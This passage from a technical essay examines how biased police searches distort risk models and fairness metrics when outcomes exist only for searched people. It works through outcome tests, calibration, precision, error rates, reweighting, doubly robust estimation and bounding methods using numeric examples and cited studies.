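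Shea (2022), in *Essays on Econometrics*, drops the assumption that an officer has one fixed threshold for each group. The officer may instead search, say, 10% of white drivers with a 10% risk and 20% of equally risky minority drivers. Shea tests whether the same search preferences for both groups could explain an officer's record, and narrows the possibilities using circumstances that change how risky the stopped drivers are but, by assumption, don't change the officer's preferences. The officer may also have stopped different kinds of drivers in each group.

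Shea applied the test to the 50 Nashville officers with the most searches from 2010 to 2019. Eight failed at the 5% level. If none of the officers were biased, chance would produce two or three failures. Among officers who failed, bias accounted for at least 28% of searches of minority drivers. The officers who passed may still be biased, because the test detects bias only when no unbiased explanation fits an officer's searches.

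The estimates also suggest that the strength of bias varies with the driver's risk, and for one officer it changes direction. As with officers who misjudge risk, extra searches cause bias reversal by lowering a group's predictions if they raise low-risk people's chance of a search proportionally more than high-risk people's. Bias that is stronger against high-risk people can instead raise the predictions. Knowing that officers search a group too much is therefore not enough to tell whether the model's predictions for that group will rise or fall.

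### Records that begin with a stop

All of these studies except Yuan and Ye's start with people whom police had already stopped. Knox and colleagues argue that if the stops were biased, the people in the records are not comparable across groups. In their example, which concerns the use of force, an officer stops black people for anything from jaywalking to assault but white people only for assault. Suppose the officer uses force in 30% of assault stops of black people, 20% of assault stops of white people and 2% of jaywalking stops. If half the black people stopped were jaywalking, the officer uses force in 16% of all stops of black people and 20% of all stops of white people. The officer seems more lenient toward black people overall, but uses force against them more often in assault stops.

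Gaebler, Goel and four co-authors replied in 2020 that concerns about this kind of selection "may be misplaced". They studied discrimination only in the later decision, such as a prosecutor's decision after an arrest. Their key assumption, "subset ignorability", is that among people who reach that decision and look alike in the records, race is unrelated to how the decision-maker would treat them if they were perceived as black, or as white. If this holds, an ordinary comparison of such people across races measures discrimination at that stage, even if the earlier stage was biased.

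Knox and colleagues answer that biased stops would satisfy this assumption only if different errors happened to cancel exactly. In their example, officers would have to use force as often in jaywalking stops as in assault stops. They recommend calculating a range of possible answers instead.

Much of this disagreement is about how detailed the records are. The reply is reasonable if they list the offence, because an analyst can then compare assaults with assaults. But if they list only suspicious behaviour, the black people in that category may still include many whom the officer would have ignored had they been white. Ordinary stop records are often closer to this second case, which favours Knox and colleagues.

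Recent evidence also suggests that the problem is large enough to matter. Goncalves, Mello and Weisburst (2025), in *Selection Bias and Racial Disparities in Police Use of Force*, studied arrests in Chicago and Seattle. Black people made up 56% of those arrested but an estimated 49% of those whom at least one officer would have arrested. The estimate is based on the officers who make the most arrests. Officers used force in 2.3% of arrests of non-black people, and the rate for black people was 0.55 percentage points higher. In the paper's model, if officers had arrested non-black people as readily as black people, the extra arrests would have involved no force, and the non-black rate would have been about 1.7%. This correction doubles the gap to 1.1 points. About 70% of the corrected gap remains among people of the same sex and age arrested for the same type of offence.

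A larger gap can arise without discrimination in the use of force. *Sequential Sensitivity Analysis for Multiple Assumptions* (Leavitt, Bowers and Miratrix, 2026) examined New York stops from 2003 to 2013. It first assumed various levels of discrimination in stops, then tested how the results would change if some encounters in the same patrol context were more likely than others to be with minority civilians. The disparity in force was substantial under plausible levels of discrimination in stops, but small differences in whom officers encountered could explain it without discrimination in force. This could happen, for example, if officers who use force readily also patrol blocks with more minority residents. Census data showed that most patrol areas are mixed enough for such differences to be possible.

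Biased stops can distort search records in the same way, although neither of these studies is about searches. For example, two identical groups might each have 100 people, with 20 at each risk level (0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5) and nothing in the data to tell them apart. Officers search white people at a threshold of 0.45 and the disfavoured group at 0.35. Police stop everyone in the disfavoured group, and either all the white people or only those with a risk of at least 0.4.

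| | Disfavoured group, police stop everyone | White people, police stop everyone | White people, police stop only the riskier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of stopped people searched | 40% | 20% | 50% |
| Hit rate | 45% | 50% | 50% |
| Share of stopped people with a recorded find (label Y·S) | 18% | 10% | 25% |
| Average true risk of stopped people | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.45 |

When police stop everyone, the robust outcome test correctly indicates bias. When they ignore less risky white people, the search rate for white people rises to 50% and the test becomes inconclusive, although officers search the same people. Something similar may have happened in New York, where the white pedestrians whom police stopped appear to have been riskier than the others. Gaebler and Goel think discrimination in stops is the likely reason.

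A rule trained on the searched sample predicts a risk of 0.45 for the disfavoured group and 0.50 for white people, whichever white people police stop. But the accuracy of these predictions for the people stopped depends on whom police stop. If police stop everyone, the rule overestimates risk by 0.15 for the disfavoured group and 0.20 for white people. If they stop everyone in the disfavoured group but only the riskier white people, the overestimate for white people falls to 0.05, while the other stays at 0.15. Biased searching alone therefore makes the predictions more accurate for the disfavoured group, but with biased stopping as well, they are more accurate for white people.

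Under label Y·S, biased stopping changes which group gets the higher score. With c_min at 0.20, the rule flags nobody if police stop everyone, and flags the white people if police stop only the riskier ones. Searching more members of a group raises its score under this label, while stopping more members without searching them lowers it. If officers are biased in both stops and searches, their agency can't tell from the scores how much each bias contributed. These results are inferences from Rambachan and Roth's model, which takes the stops as given.

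### How closely τ can be measured

A hit rate sets an upper limit on the threshold of officers who judge risk correctly. In Nashville, where the hit rate was about 21%, a single threshold for all drivers could be at most 21%, and could be far lower. A hit rate of 45% could come from officers who search only people with a 45% risk, or from officers who search equal numbers of people with 5% and 85% risks. Since τ is the difference between two thresholds, two hit rates can't determine it. If the robust outcome test's condition holds, adding search rates can establish that τ is positive, but not how large it is.

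Most studies that estimate the size of bias don't measure it in percentage points of risk, as τ does. Shea bounds the share of searches due to bias, and Jung and colleagues measure differences in the odds of a search. Converting either figure to τ requires knowing how many people have risks between the two thresholds, because the same τ leads to more extra searches when more people fall in that range. The threshold test estimates τ in the right units, but only by assuming the shape of the risk curve.

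An auditor could test for bias reversal without knowing τ exactly by ranking agencies, or periods in one agency, from least to most biased. The California results don't provide such a ranking. An agency with an inconclusive result may be just as biased as one where the test indicated discrimination, especially if the groups' average risks are far apart. Gaebler and Goel suspect that larger gaps in search and hit rates indicate more discrimination, but say that proving this would probably require further assumptions about how risk is distributed.

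## What ordinary fairness metrics show when only searched people have outcomes

An auditor who can't measure the officers' bias can still examine the finished rule, usually by computing fairness metrics for each group and comparing them. The law sometimes requires part of this work. Under the EU's AI Act, for example, high-risk systems must reach an appropriate level of accuracy and come with technical documentation. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* warns that accuracy figures based only on observed outcomes may be wrong, and that the documentation may then leave out the cases that matter most for policy.

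The flagged share is the only standard metric that can be calculated correctly from search records. The others can be very inaccurate, and one can make the wrong group look worse. An audit can't tell from any of these metrics, including the flagged share, whether the officers' bias shaped the rule.

### The same rule measured on two sets of people

In the earlier two-type example at τ = 0.2, suppose each group has 1,000 people, half type A and half type B. The groups have identical risks. Officers search members of the disfavoured group whose risk is at least 0.25 and white people whose risk is at least 0.45. With c_min at 0.42, the rule trained on these searches flags type B in the disfavoured group and both types among white people.

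| | Searched | Searched, with contraband | Everyone | Everyone, with contraband |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disfavoured group, type A (not flagged) | 300 | 120 | 500 | 150 |
| Disfavoured group, type B (flagged) | 400 | 180 | 500 | 200 |
| White people, type A (flagged) | 100 | 50 | 500 | 150 |
| White people, type B (flagged) | 200 | 110 | 500 | 200 |

In the first row, for instance, officers search the 300 people with risks of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 and find contraband on 30 + 40 + 50 = 120 of them. They don't search the 200 people with risks of 0.1 and 0.2, 30 of whom have contraband.

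These counts are enough to work out every metric, both for the searched sample and for everyone.

| | Disfavoured group, searched sample | White people, searched sample | Disfavoured group, everyone | White people, everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged share | 57% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Precision | 45% | 53% | 40% | 35% |
| True positive rate | 60% | 100% | 57% | 100% |
| False positive rate | 55% | 100% | 46% | 100% |
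| Predicted minus actual risk, type A | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Predicted minus actual risk, type B | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.15 |

A real auditor could fill in the two columns for the searched sample but only the top row of the columns for everyone.

### The flagged share

The share of a group that a rule flags can be calculated without outcomes, so missing outcomes don't affect it. In *The Fragility of Fairness*, Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024) used 14 standard datasets from fairness research to calculate how far various data problems could distort each common metric. Demographic parity, which compares flagged shares, was the most robust.

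The auditor still has to decide who counts as "everyone". If an agency plans to use the rule on all residents but has records only of people police stopped, it knows the flagged share only for those people. Fawkes and colleagues give the example of a firm with such a bad reputation that women don't apply. Comparing its hires with its applicants could make the firm look fair.

In the example, the rule flags 50% of the disfavoured group and 100% of white people. These figures are accurate, but the gap has several possible explanations. The disfavoured group might carry contraband less often, or officers might have searched so many of its low-risk members that the model's predictions fell. If the officers had been less biased, the rule would have flagged 100% of the disfavoured group too. An auditor can't learn this from one snapshot of the rule, because the agency has records from only one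 set of officers.

### Calibration

The rule's predictions are, by construction, perfectly calibrated in the searched sample, for both groups and at every τ. The model predicts E[Y | X, R, S = 1], the fraction of searched people of each type who had contraband, and the calibration check compares that prediction with the same fraction. Testing on held-out searches gives the same result, apart from chance, because the same officers selected those people too.

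Among everyone, however, the model overestimates risk, as Rambachan and Roth's proof implies. It overestimates by 0.20 for white people of type A and 0.15 for those of type B, and by 0.10 and 0.05 for the same types in the disfavoured group. An auditor who checked calibration would therefore approve a model that overestimates everyone's risk, and does so more for white people even though the two groups are identical.

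Even if the auditor knew every outcome, good calibration wouldn't rule out discrimination. Corbett-Davies and Goel illustrate this with redlining, the illegal practice of refusing loans to whole neighbourhoods. A bank could score applicants by neighbourhood alone, ignoring income and credit history. If people of different races default equally often within each neighbourhood, the scores are calibrated by race, but the bank can use them to turn away creditworthy minority applicants who live in riskier areas.

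### Precision

Precision ranks the two groups in the wrong order when it is calculated only from searched people. Among everyone the rule flags, 200 of 500 members of the disfavoured group have contraband (40%), compared with 350 of 1,000 white people (35%), so the rule is flagging white people with less reason. In the searched sample, 180 of the 400 flagged members of the disfavoured group had contraband (45%), compared with 160 of the 300 flagged white people (53%). An auditor who relied on the searched sample might conclude that the rule flags the disfavoured group on less evidence, and ask the agency to be even more lenient towards that group.

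The order changes because officers searched 400 of the 500 flagged members of the disfavoured group but only 300 of the 1,000 flagged white people. Those 300 were the white people most likely to have contraband. Only 27% of the other 700 have contraband, and their outcomes are missing.

As bias increases, the two versions of this metric move in opposite directions. When τ goes from 0 to 0.1 to 0.2, the disfavoured group's precision in the searched sample falls from 53% to 48% to 45%, while its precision among everyone stays at 35% and then rises to 40%. At τ = 0.4 the rule flags nobody in the group, so precision is undefined.

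Counting unsearched people as innocent doesn't solve the problem. It correctly shows higher precision for the disfavoured group, but the figures are 36% for that group and 16% for white people, a gap of 20 percentage points when the true gap is five. These are the lowest figures consistent with the records. If every unsearched person had contraband, precision would be 56% for the disfavoured group and 86% for white people. Fawkes and colleagues likewise found that precision-based comparisons were the most fragile of those they tested, and that realistic problems with the data can leave a range too wide to be informative.

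### Error rates

The true and false positive rates are closer to their real values in this example, but that is partly luck. Among searched members of the disfavoured group, 400 had no contraband, and the rule flags the 220 of them who were type B, so the false positive rate is 55%. In the whole group, 650 people have no contraband and 300 of them are type B, so the real rate is 46%. The searched sample exaggerates the rate because officers searched 220 of the 300 type B people without contraband, but only 180 of the 350 type A people without it.

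White people's rates are right only because the rule flags all of them, which makes both rates 100% in any sample.

Now suppose the agency replaces the rule with one that flags type B in both groups and type A in neither. Because the groups are identical, the new rule's precision, true positive rate and false positive rate are the same for both. In the searched sample, however, the rule appears to treat the groups differently.

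| Rule that flags only type B | Disfavoured group, searched sample | White people, searched sample | Either group, everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 45% | 55% | 40% |
| True positive rate | 60% | 69% | 57% |
| False positive rate | 55% | 64% | 46% |

An auditor would find gaps of about ten points on all three metrics, caused only by officers' unequal thresholds. If the agency then adjusted the rule to close one of these gaps, it would create a real disparity, which is the residual unfairness that Kallus and Zhou describe.

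Error rates have another weakness, unrelated to missing outcomes. Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that an accurate model with a single threshold will produce different error rates for two groups if one really has more high-risk members. This is the infra-marginality problem again, applied to a rule instead of an officer. In the table above, the groups' risks differ only within the searched sample, because officers used different standards to decide whom to search in each group. In real records, both causes may affect the error rates, and an auditor can't separate them using error rates alone.

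*Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) notes that selective outcomes can misrepresent a model's performance for groups that are underrepresented in the labelled data. In search records, the underrepresented group may be the one officers favour. Here the searched sample contains 70% of the disfavoured group but only 30% of white people, and the precision and calibration figures have larger errors for white people.

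### Two cities with identical records

Even together, these metrics don't show whether officers were biased. To see why, suppose a second city has unbiased officers who search anyone whose risk is at least 0.25. Its disfavoured group is the same as the first city's. Each type also has the same number of white people with risks of 0.5 and 0.6 as in the first city, but the other 700 white people all have a risk of 0.2.

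Officers in the second city search the same members of the disfavoured group as officers in the first, because the threshold for that group is 0.25 in both cities. As in the first city, they search 100 white people of type A and find contraband on 50, and they search 200 of type B and find it on 110. The two cities therefore have the same records, model and rule, and every metric an auditor can compute is the same, even though τ is 0.2 in one city and zero in the other.

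In the first city, bias lowered the disfavoured group's flagged share from 100% to 50%. There was no bias in the second city. The cities differ only in their search costs and in the risks of the white people nobody searched.

The robust outcome test from the last section also gives the same answer in both cities. Officers search the disfavoured group more often and find contraband in a smaller share of those searches, so the test indicates bias. That result is correct for the first city but not for the second, where the condition the test relies on fails. An auditor who thinks the second city's pattern of risks is implausible can reasonably conclude that officers were biased, but this requires an assumption about how risk is distributed that no fairness metric provides.

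### When the rule itself chooses whom to search

In the cases so far, officers chose whom to search, and the auditor tested a new rule on their records. Once the agency adopts the rule, the rule determines who is searched and therefore who has an outcome. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* analyzes this situation for lenders, schools and courts, whose decisions determine which outcomes they see. Using three measures of disparity between groups, it compares accepted people with the whole population and proves that zero disparity among the accepted doesn't guarantee zero disparity overall.

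One measure compares how common the outcome is in each group. Translated into searches, the proof uses this identity:

hit rate = share of the group with contraband × (share of carriers searched ÷ share of the whole group searched).

In the first city, 35% of each group carries contraband. Officers search 86% of carriers and 70% of everyone in the disfavoured group, so the hit rate is 0.35 × 0.86 ÷ 0.70, or 43%. Among white people they search 46% of carriers and 30% of everyone, so the hit rate is 53%. The hit rates differ by ten points even though both groups carry contraband at the same rate. With other numbers, two groups that carry contraband at different rates could have the same hit rate.

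Another measure, equality of opportunity, here means equal true positive rates. If the agency searches only people the rule flags, every carrier it knows about was flagged. The measured rate is therefore 100% for every group, and the measured disparity is zero, however many carriers the rule misses. The false positive rate is useless for the same reason, since everyone known not to be a carrier was also flagged.

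Measured precision, by contrast, becomes accurate if the agency searches everyone it flags, as in the earlier retraining example. In the first city, the agency would then see the true 40% and 35% instead of the 45% and 53% in the officers' records.

In the paper's simulated lending market, three existing algorithms had to keep the disparity in true positive rates low, but could measure it only among accepted borrowers. Their average disparities were 0.30, 0.37 and 0.41. A fourth algorithm that only maximized reward had a disparity of 0.38, so the fairness constraint made little difference overall. When the algorithm with a disparity of 0.37 received everyone's true outcomes, its disparity dropped to 0.05.

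The paper's own method did as well without the true outcomes. It predicts the missing outcomes, and it accepts some riskier borrowers so that the people whose outcomes it knows are more like the people it rejects. Its average disparity was 0.03, compared with 0.05 for a variant that always rejects the least promising applicants.

An agency, such as the one in the first city, can also fill in the missing outcomes with its own model's predictions and then compute the metrics for everyone. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* shows how much error this adds. The estimated share of a group with contraband is off by the share of the group not searched times the model's average error on those people.

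| | Disfavoured group | White people |
|---|---|---|
| Share not searched | 30% | 70% |
| Average overestimate for people not searched | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Error added (the product) | 0.075 | 0.175 |
| Estimated share with contraband | 42.5% | 52.5% |
| True share with contraband | 35% | 35% |

The model is equally wrong about unsearched people in both groups, but it fills in many more outcomes for white people. That difference alone produces a false ten-point gap. An auditor therefore can't dismiss the problem by showing that the model's errors are the same for each group.

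This arithmetic holds no matter who selected the people. The paper's remedies are harder to apply here because the paper assumes that the decision-maker uses only recorded features to select people, while officers also use what they see on the street.

### When the decision changes the outcome

A search reveals whether someone has contraband but doesn't affect whether they have it. Many other official decisions do change the outcome they are meant to address, and *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (Coston, Mishler and colleagues, 2020) studies fairness metrics for those decisions.

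Their example is a model that predicts which students will fail an exam, so that teachers can offer tutoring. Everyone who gets a tutor passes, but the sessions clash with girls' sports practice, so only boys attend. Say there are 100 boys and 100 girls, and 40 of each would fail without help. The model identifies all 80 correctly, and 20 of the 40 boys get a tutor and pass. In the records, 80 boys passed and the model had flagged 20 of them, a false positive rate of 25%. For girls the rate is zero. The model looks unfair to boys, although it made no mistakes. (The numbers are invented.)

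Let Y⁰ be the outcome a person would have if the agency did nothing, and Y¹ the outcome if it intervened. The records contain Y¹ for people with S = 1 and Y⁰ for everyone else, but teachers deciding whom to help need to know Y⁰. Coston and colleagues prove three theorems, on equal base rates, equal predictive values and equal error rates. In each case, parity in the recorded outcomes implies parity in Y⁰ only if differences between the groups in who gets help, and in how well it works, cancel exactly.

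For base rates, it is enough that members of both groups with the same Y⁰ are equally likely to get help, and that the joint distribution of help and Y¹ is the same in both groups. Coston and colleagues think this is unlikely in child welfare or criminal justice, where research suggests that agencies intervene more often with some races than with others at the same true risk.

They also simulated a fairness correction. Two groups had the same risk without treatment, but one was treated 71% of the time and the other 40%. Before the correction, people who would have had a bad outcome without treatment received an average risk score of 0.50 in both groups. After a correction that equalized error rates in the recorded outcomes, their average score fell to 0.42 in the group treated more often and 0.36 in the group treated less often, so the model became worse at identifying need, especially in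 the group already getting less help.

Coston and colleagues' real data cover more than 30,000 calls to a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff decide whether to investigate each call, and the outcome is whether someone refers the family again within six months. They trained one model on all the recorded outcomes and another to predict what would happen without an investigation. Judged by recorded outcomes, the second model seemed poorly calibrated by race, because staff investigated black families more often and investigations reduced the risk of another referral. They then estimated what would have happened without an investigation, using a doubly robust estimator, which combines models of the outcome and of the staff's decision. By those estimates, the second model was well calibrated for both races, while the first underestimated risk for both.

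This finding assumes that the records include everything that influenced both the staff's decision and the outcome. The researchers consider that plausible for the hotline, but nobody can test it. Cases where a child was later placed outside the home provide some support. If each model selected half the calls for investigation, the second model would include 73% of these cases and the first about half.

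The two problems require different data. Searching someone doesn't change whether they have contraband, so Y⁰ and Y¹ are the same, and the useful records are of people officers searched. For the hotline, the useful records are of calls staff didn't investigate. A dataset can also have both problems. Fawkes and colleagues describe a bank that sees repayment only on loans it approves and sets interest rates that affect whether borrowers can repay.

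### Changing the decision or changing the group

Coston and colleagues call their metrics counterfactual because they are based on what would have happened under a different decision. "Counterfactual fairness" usually refers instead to the definition in *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017), under which a prediction is fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group.

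This involves changing more than one entry in a file, because group membership may have affected other entries. In one example from Kusner and colleagues, members of a certain race prefer red cars but drive no more dangerously than anyone else. Aggressive drivers of every race also prefer red cars. An insurer that prices by car colour and ignores race will overcharge careful members of that race. To find such effects, they need a causal model of how group membership influences everything else.

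Even with a correct causal diagram, the data often can't determine the answer, so *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) calculates a range of possible values. Coston and colleagues have a more basic objection. Suppose a girl is likely to fail an exam because her parents and teachers gave her less support than they would have given a boy. Treating her as if she had always been a boy might deny her a tutor she needs.

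Kusner and colleagues' definition does detect a difference in treatment when applied to the rule in the first city. If group membership doesn't affect a person's type, the rule would flag a disfavoured person of type A if that person were white. An auditor can discover this without search outcomes. But the result is the same in the second city, where officers were unbiased. Bias reversal depends on a different counterfactual, in which everyone keeps their group and risk but the officers who produced the records apply a different τ.

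## Audits that estimate the missing outcomes from existing records

Two cities can have identical records even if only one of them has biased officers. To estimate outcomes for people who weren't searched, an auditor therefore has to assume something about them. Several methods make such estimates without new searches. Methods with the strongest assumptions give exact answers, and the others give ranges.

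This example uses the first city from the last section, where officers have a bias of τ = 0.2. Each group has 1,000 people, half type A and half type B. In both groups, the true risk is 0.30 for type A and 0.40 for type B.

### Reweighting the people officers searched

The simplest method weights the searched people so that their mix of recorded features matches the whole population's. Officers searched 100 of the 500 white people of type A, so each of the 100 counts as five people. They searched 200 of the 500 white people of type B, so each of those counts as two and a half.

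Kallus and Zhou used weights like these for their New York estimates. The weight is the chance that someone with given features belongs to the population the rule will judge, divided by the chance that such a person appears in the labelled data. According to their Proposition 6, the weighted error rates in the labelled data equal the error rates in the population if outcomes are missing at random. The weights can be wrong by a constant factor for each group without changing the error rates, because each rate is a fraction within one group and the factor cancels.

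The method requires the recorded features of people without outcomes. An agency that logs every stop has these features for everyone it stopped. It can use them to estimate each person's chance of being searched, with a model such as logistic regression, and then weight each searched person by one divided by that chance. An agency that logs only its searches needs a second dataset that describes the population in the same terms, which is hard to find. Kallus and Zhou used census data for the race and precinct of New York's residents, but the census doesn't record behavior such as furtive movements. Every type of person must also have some chance of being searched, because weighting can't supply outcomes for a type that is never searched.

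Kallus and Zhou tried the method on 100,000 simulated loan applicants whose approval depended only on recorded features. A fairness correction based on approved applicants always set a harsher threshold for the disadvantaged group than complete data would have set. Reweighting removed this extra harshness.

This kind of approval doesn't apply in the first city, because officers there also use what they see on the street. The rule that flags type B in both groups and type A in neither treats the two groups identically.

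| Rule that flags only type B | Disfavoured group, searched sample | White people, searched sample | Disfavoured group, reweighted | White people, reweighted | Either group, truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 45% | 55% | 45% | 55% | 40% |
| True positive rate | 60% | 69% | 53% | 52% | 57% |
| False positive rate | 55% | 64% | 48% | 47% | 46% |

Reweighting removes nearly all of the false gap in the two error rates but none of the false gap in precision. The error rates depend on how many carriers and how many innocent people belong to each type, and the weights largely correct that mix. Precision here depends only on type B, and all searched white people of type B have the same weight, so weighting them can't change the fraction who had contraband. Different numbers in the example would change how close the error rates come to the truth, but reweighting would still leave precision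 unchanged.

### Adding a prediction for everyone

The doubly robust estimator combines weights with a model's predictions. It gives each person the value

(S/π)(Y − μ) + μ

and averages these values over everyone. S is 1 if officers searched the person and 0 if not. π is the chance of a search for someone with the same recorded features and group. μ is the predicted outcome, which a model learns from searched people. Y is the actual outcome, and the formula needs it only for searched people, because S = 0 removes the first term for everyone else.

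For white people of type A, π is 0.20 and μ is 0.50. An unsearched man gets a value of 0.50. A searched man gets 0.50 + 0.50/0.20, or 3, if he had contraband, and 0.50 − 0.50/0.20, or −2, if he didn't. An individual's risk can't be 3 or −2, but the average across the group makes sense as a risk. The values for 50 men at 3, 50 at −2 and 400 at 0.50 add up to 250, and dividing by 500 gives 0.50.

"Doubly robust" means that the average stays right if only one of π and μ is wrong. If the model had predicted 0.40 instead of 0.50, the searched men's outcomes would correct the average to 0.50. The average is also 0.50 if μ is right but the auditor estimates π as 0.25. If the auditor makes both mistakes, the average is 0.48. The remaining error is a product of the two models' errors, so it is small when each model is only moderately wrong. Auditors can therefore use flexible machine-learning models,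 even though these are never exactly right.

To compute a fairness metric, the auditor uses the corrected value in place of the missing Y. Precision is the average corrected value among flagged people. The true positive rate is the sum of the corrected values among flagged people divided by the sum among everyone. For calibration, the auditor averages the corrected values among people with similar scores.

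Coston and colleagues used this estimator for the child welfare hotline, with the roles swapped because they needed outcomes for calls that staff didn't investigate. They first tested it on simulated data, where they knew what would have happened to everyone without help. The doubly robust estimates were closest to the truth, while evaluating against recorded outcomes made the worse model look better.

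For the real calls, later placements of children outside the home also support the doubly robust evaluation. The model that the evaluation favoured had an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.62 for these placements, while the other model had 0.48, slightly worse than guessing. The AUC is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen case that led to placement above one that did not.

The assumption that outcomes are missing at random is easier to believe for the hotline calls than for police stops, because a stop form records far less of what the officer knew. Each call came with more than 1,000 features, including the staff's own ratings of risk and danger.

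### Comparing equally accurate models

An auditor may also want to know whether another model would perform as well with a smaller disparity between groups. In several areas of US law, an organization whose decisions burden one group more than others must show a business necessity for them, which is difficult if an equally accurate model would reduce the disparity.

Models with nearly the same overall accuracy can make quite different predictions about individuals. Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (2021), in *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*, therefore set a limit on average error and compute the smallest and largest disparity that any model of a chosen kind can have within that limit. They fill in missing outcomes with predictions from a model trained on the labelled cases, so they too assume that outcomes are missing at random.

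Their test used 7,414 personal loan applications to Commonwealth Bank of Australia, which funded about 45% of them. They compared applicants from socioeconomically disadvantaged regions with everyone else. An evaluation that included only funded applicants understated the disparity for every method they tried. Filling in the missing outcomes led to models with smaller disparities and comparable accuracy. But they had simulated both the funding decisions and the defaults from recorded features so that every applicant would have an outcome. This made the outcomes missing at random, so the experiment can't show how the method performs when outcomes are not missing at random.

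They also audited COMPAS, with models that used only a defendant's age and number of prior offences. Among models whose error on the training data was within 1% of COMPAS's, the average predicted risk of black defendants ranged from 6 percentage points below that of white defendants to 12 points above it, while for COMPAS it was 19 points above. Among people who didn't reoffend, the gap was 4 to 12 points for these models and 17 for COMPAS, so a model about as accurate as COMPAS could shrink that gap but not close it.

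This is fairly strong evidence that COMPAS's disparities were not necessary for its accuracy on these data. However, the data omit defendants who stayed in jail, and Coston and colleagues did not correct for that.

### When the estimate is the number under audit

The doubly robust estimate for white people of type A was 0.50, but their true risk is 0.30. More records wouldn't correct this, because when π and μ are both right, the first term of the formula averages zero within each type. That leaves only μ, which is E[Y | X, R, S = 1], the prediction the auditor set out to check. Reweighting gives the same answer. For type A in the disfavoured group, both methods return 0.40, which is also the rule's prediction.

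The missing-at-random assumption also rules out the effect the auditor is looking for, because bias reversal in Rambachan and Roth's model depends on unrecorded information.

Kallus and Zhou defend the assumption for their examples by arguing that whoever selects the cases sees people's characteristics but not their outcomes. An officer can't see inside a man's pockets before searching him, but he does see some characteristics that nobody writes down, and those are enough to break the assumption. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* is more cautious. It calls the assumption plausible if the records account for the information that links selection to outcomes, and warns that the assumption may fail when decision-makers use "soft information" from interviews, documents or unlogged history.

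### Limiting how far unsearched people can differ

A type's true risk has two parts:

true risk = share searched × hit rate + share not searched × risk of the people not searched.

The records contain every number except the last. An auditor can assume a range for it and report the resulting range of true risks.

In Rambachan and Roth's model, officers search everyone within a type whose risk is above a threshold, so unsearched people can't be riskier than searched ones of the same type. Among white people of type A, the 20% who are searched have an average risk of 0.50, so they contribute 0.20 × 0.50, or 0.10, to the type's overall risk. If the other 80% have a risk between zero and 0.50, the type's true risk is between 0.10 and 0.50.

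| | Missing at random | Unsearched people no riskier than searched | Nothing assumed | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White people, type A | 0.50 | 0.10–0.50 | 0.10–0.90 | 0.30 |
| White people, type B | 0.55 | 0.22–0.55 | 0.22–0.82 | 0.40 |
| Disfavoured group, type A | 0.40 | 0.24–0.40 | 0.24–0.64 | 0.30 |
| Disfavoured group, type B | 0.45 | 0.36–0.45 | 0.36–0.56 | 0.40 |

Each middle range runs from the Y·S prediction up to the searched-sample prediction. As officers' bias grows, this range narrows for the disfavoured group, which they search too much, so an audit becomes more informative about that group.

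The middle assumption holds even if officers make random mistakes, as long as riskier people are at least as likely to be searched as less risky people. It fails if officers choose worse than chance among people who look alike in the records. Suppose a stereotype leads them to search the members of type A with risks of 0.1 and 0.4 and to overlook those at 0.5. The hit rate is 0.25, but the people they don't search have an average risk of 0.33. The auditor's range would be 0.10 to 0.25, which excludes the true risk of 0.30.

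Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, turn this approach into a general method. They define δ as the risk of unselected people minus the risk of selected people with the same recorded features. In the notation used here, a type's true risk is

μ + (1 − π)δ.

The auditor sets a lower and an upper limit for δ, which can differ from type to type. An auditor who sets both to zero assumes that outcomes are missing at random, while one who uses the widest possible limits assumes nothing. For white people of type A, the true δ is −0.25, since unsearched people have an average risk of 0.25 and searched people 0.50. The formula then gives 0.50 − 0.80 × 0.25, or 0.30.

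One way to choose the limits is to assume that unselected people's risk is between two multiples of selected people's risk. Using the same multiples for both groups can bias an audit of searches, even though it seems neutral. In the first city, unsearched white people of type A are half as risky as searched ones. If the auditor assumed a ratio between 0.5 and 1 for everybody, the estimated risk for white people of type A would range from 0.30 to 0.50, which just includes the true value. For the disfavoured group, the range would be 0.32 to 0.40, which excludes it. Officers who search a larger share of a group leave only its least risky members unsearched, so the disfavoured group's ratio is lower, about 0.38. This reasoning is an inference from Rambachan and Roth's model.

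An auditor can also use a proxy, a related outcome recorded for everyone. For example, a lender may know whether a rejected applicant defaulted on a credit card. The auditor assumes that the proxy matches the true outcome equally often among selected and unselected people. If the two match for 90% of selected people, and 5% of unselected people have the proxy outcome, the true rate among unselected people must be between 5% and 15%. Police have no obvious equivalent, since a later arrest for carrying contraband would depend on where officers patrol and whom they search. Rambachan and colleagues also derive limits from anything that changes who gets selected but is unrelated to the outcome, such as which decision-maker handles a case.

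To estimate the ranges, they split the records into parts. They train models for π and μ on one part. On another part, they compute corrected values for each end of the range, much like the doubly robust ones, and fit a model to those values. In simulations with 5,000 records and 500 features, the error was 1.9% larger than that of an ideal estimator given the true π and μ. Plugging in the estimates without a correction gave an error 18.4% larger.

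Bounding true and false positive rates takes an extra step, because unknown outcomes affect both the number of carriers the rule flags and the total number of carriers. For example, the rule that flags only type B has its lowest true positive rate when type A contains as many undiscovered carriers as the assumption allows and type B contains as few. Rambachan and colleagues find these lowest and highest values with linear programming. In the first city, if unsearched people are no riskier than searched ones, the true positive rate is between 31% and 85% for white people and between 47% and 65% for the disfavoured group, while the true figure is 57% for both.

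### How much hidden selection a finding can survive

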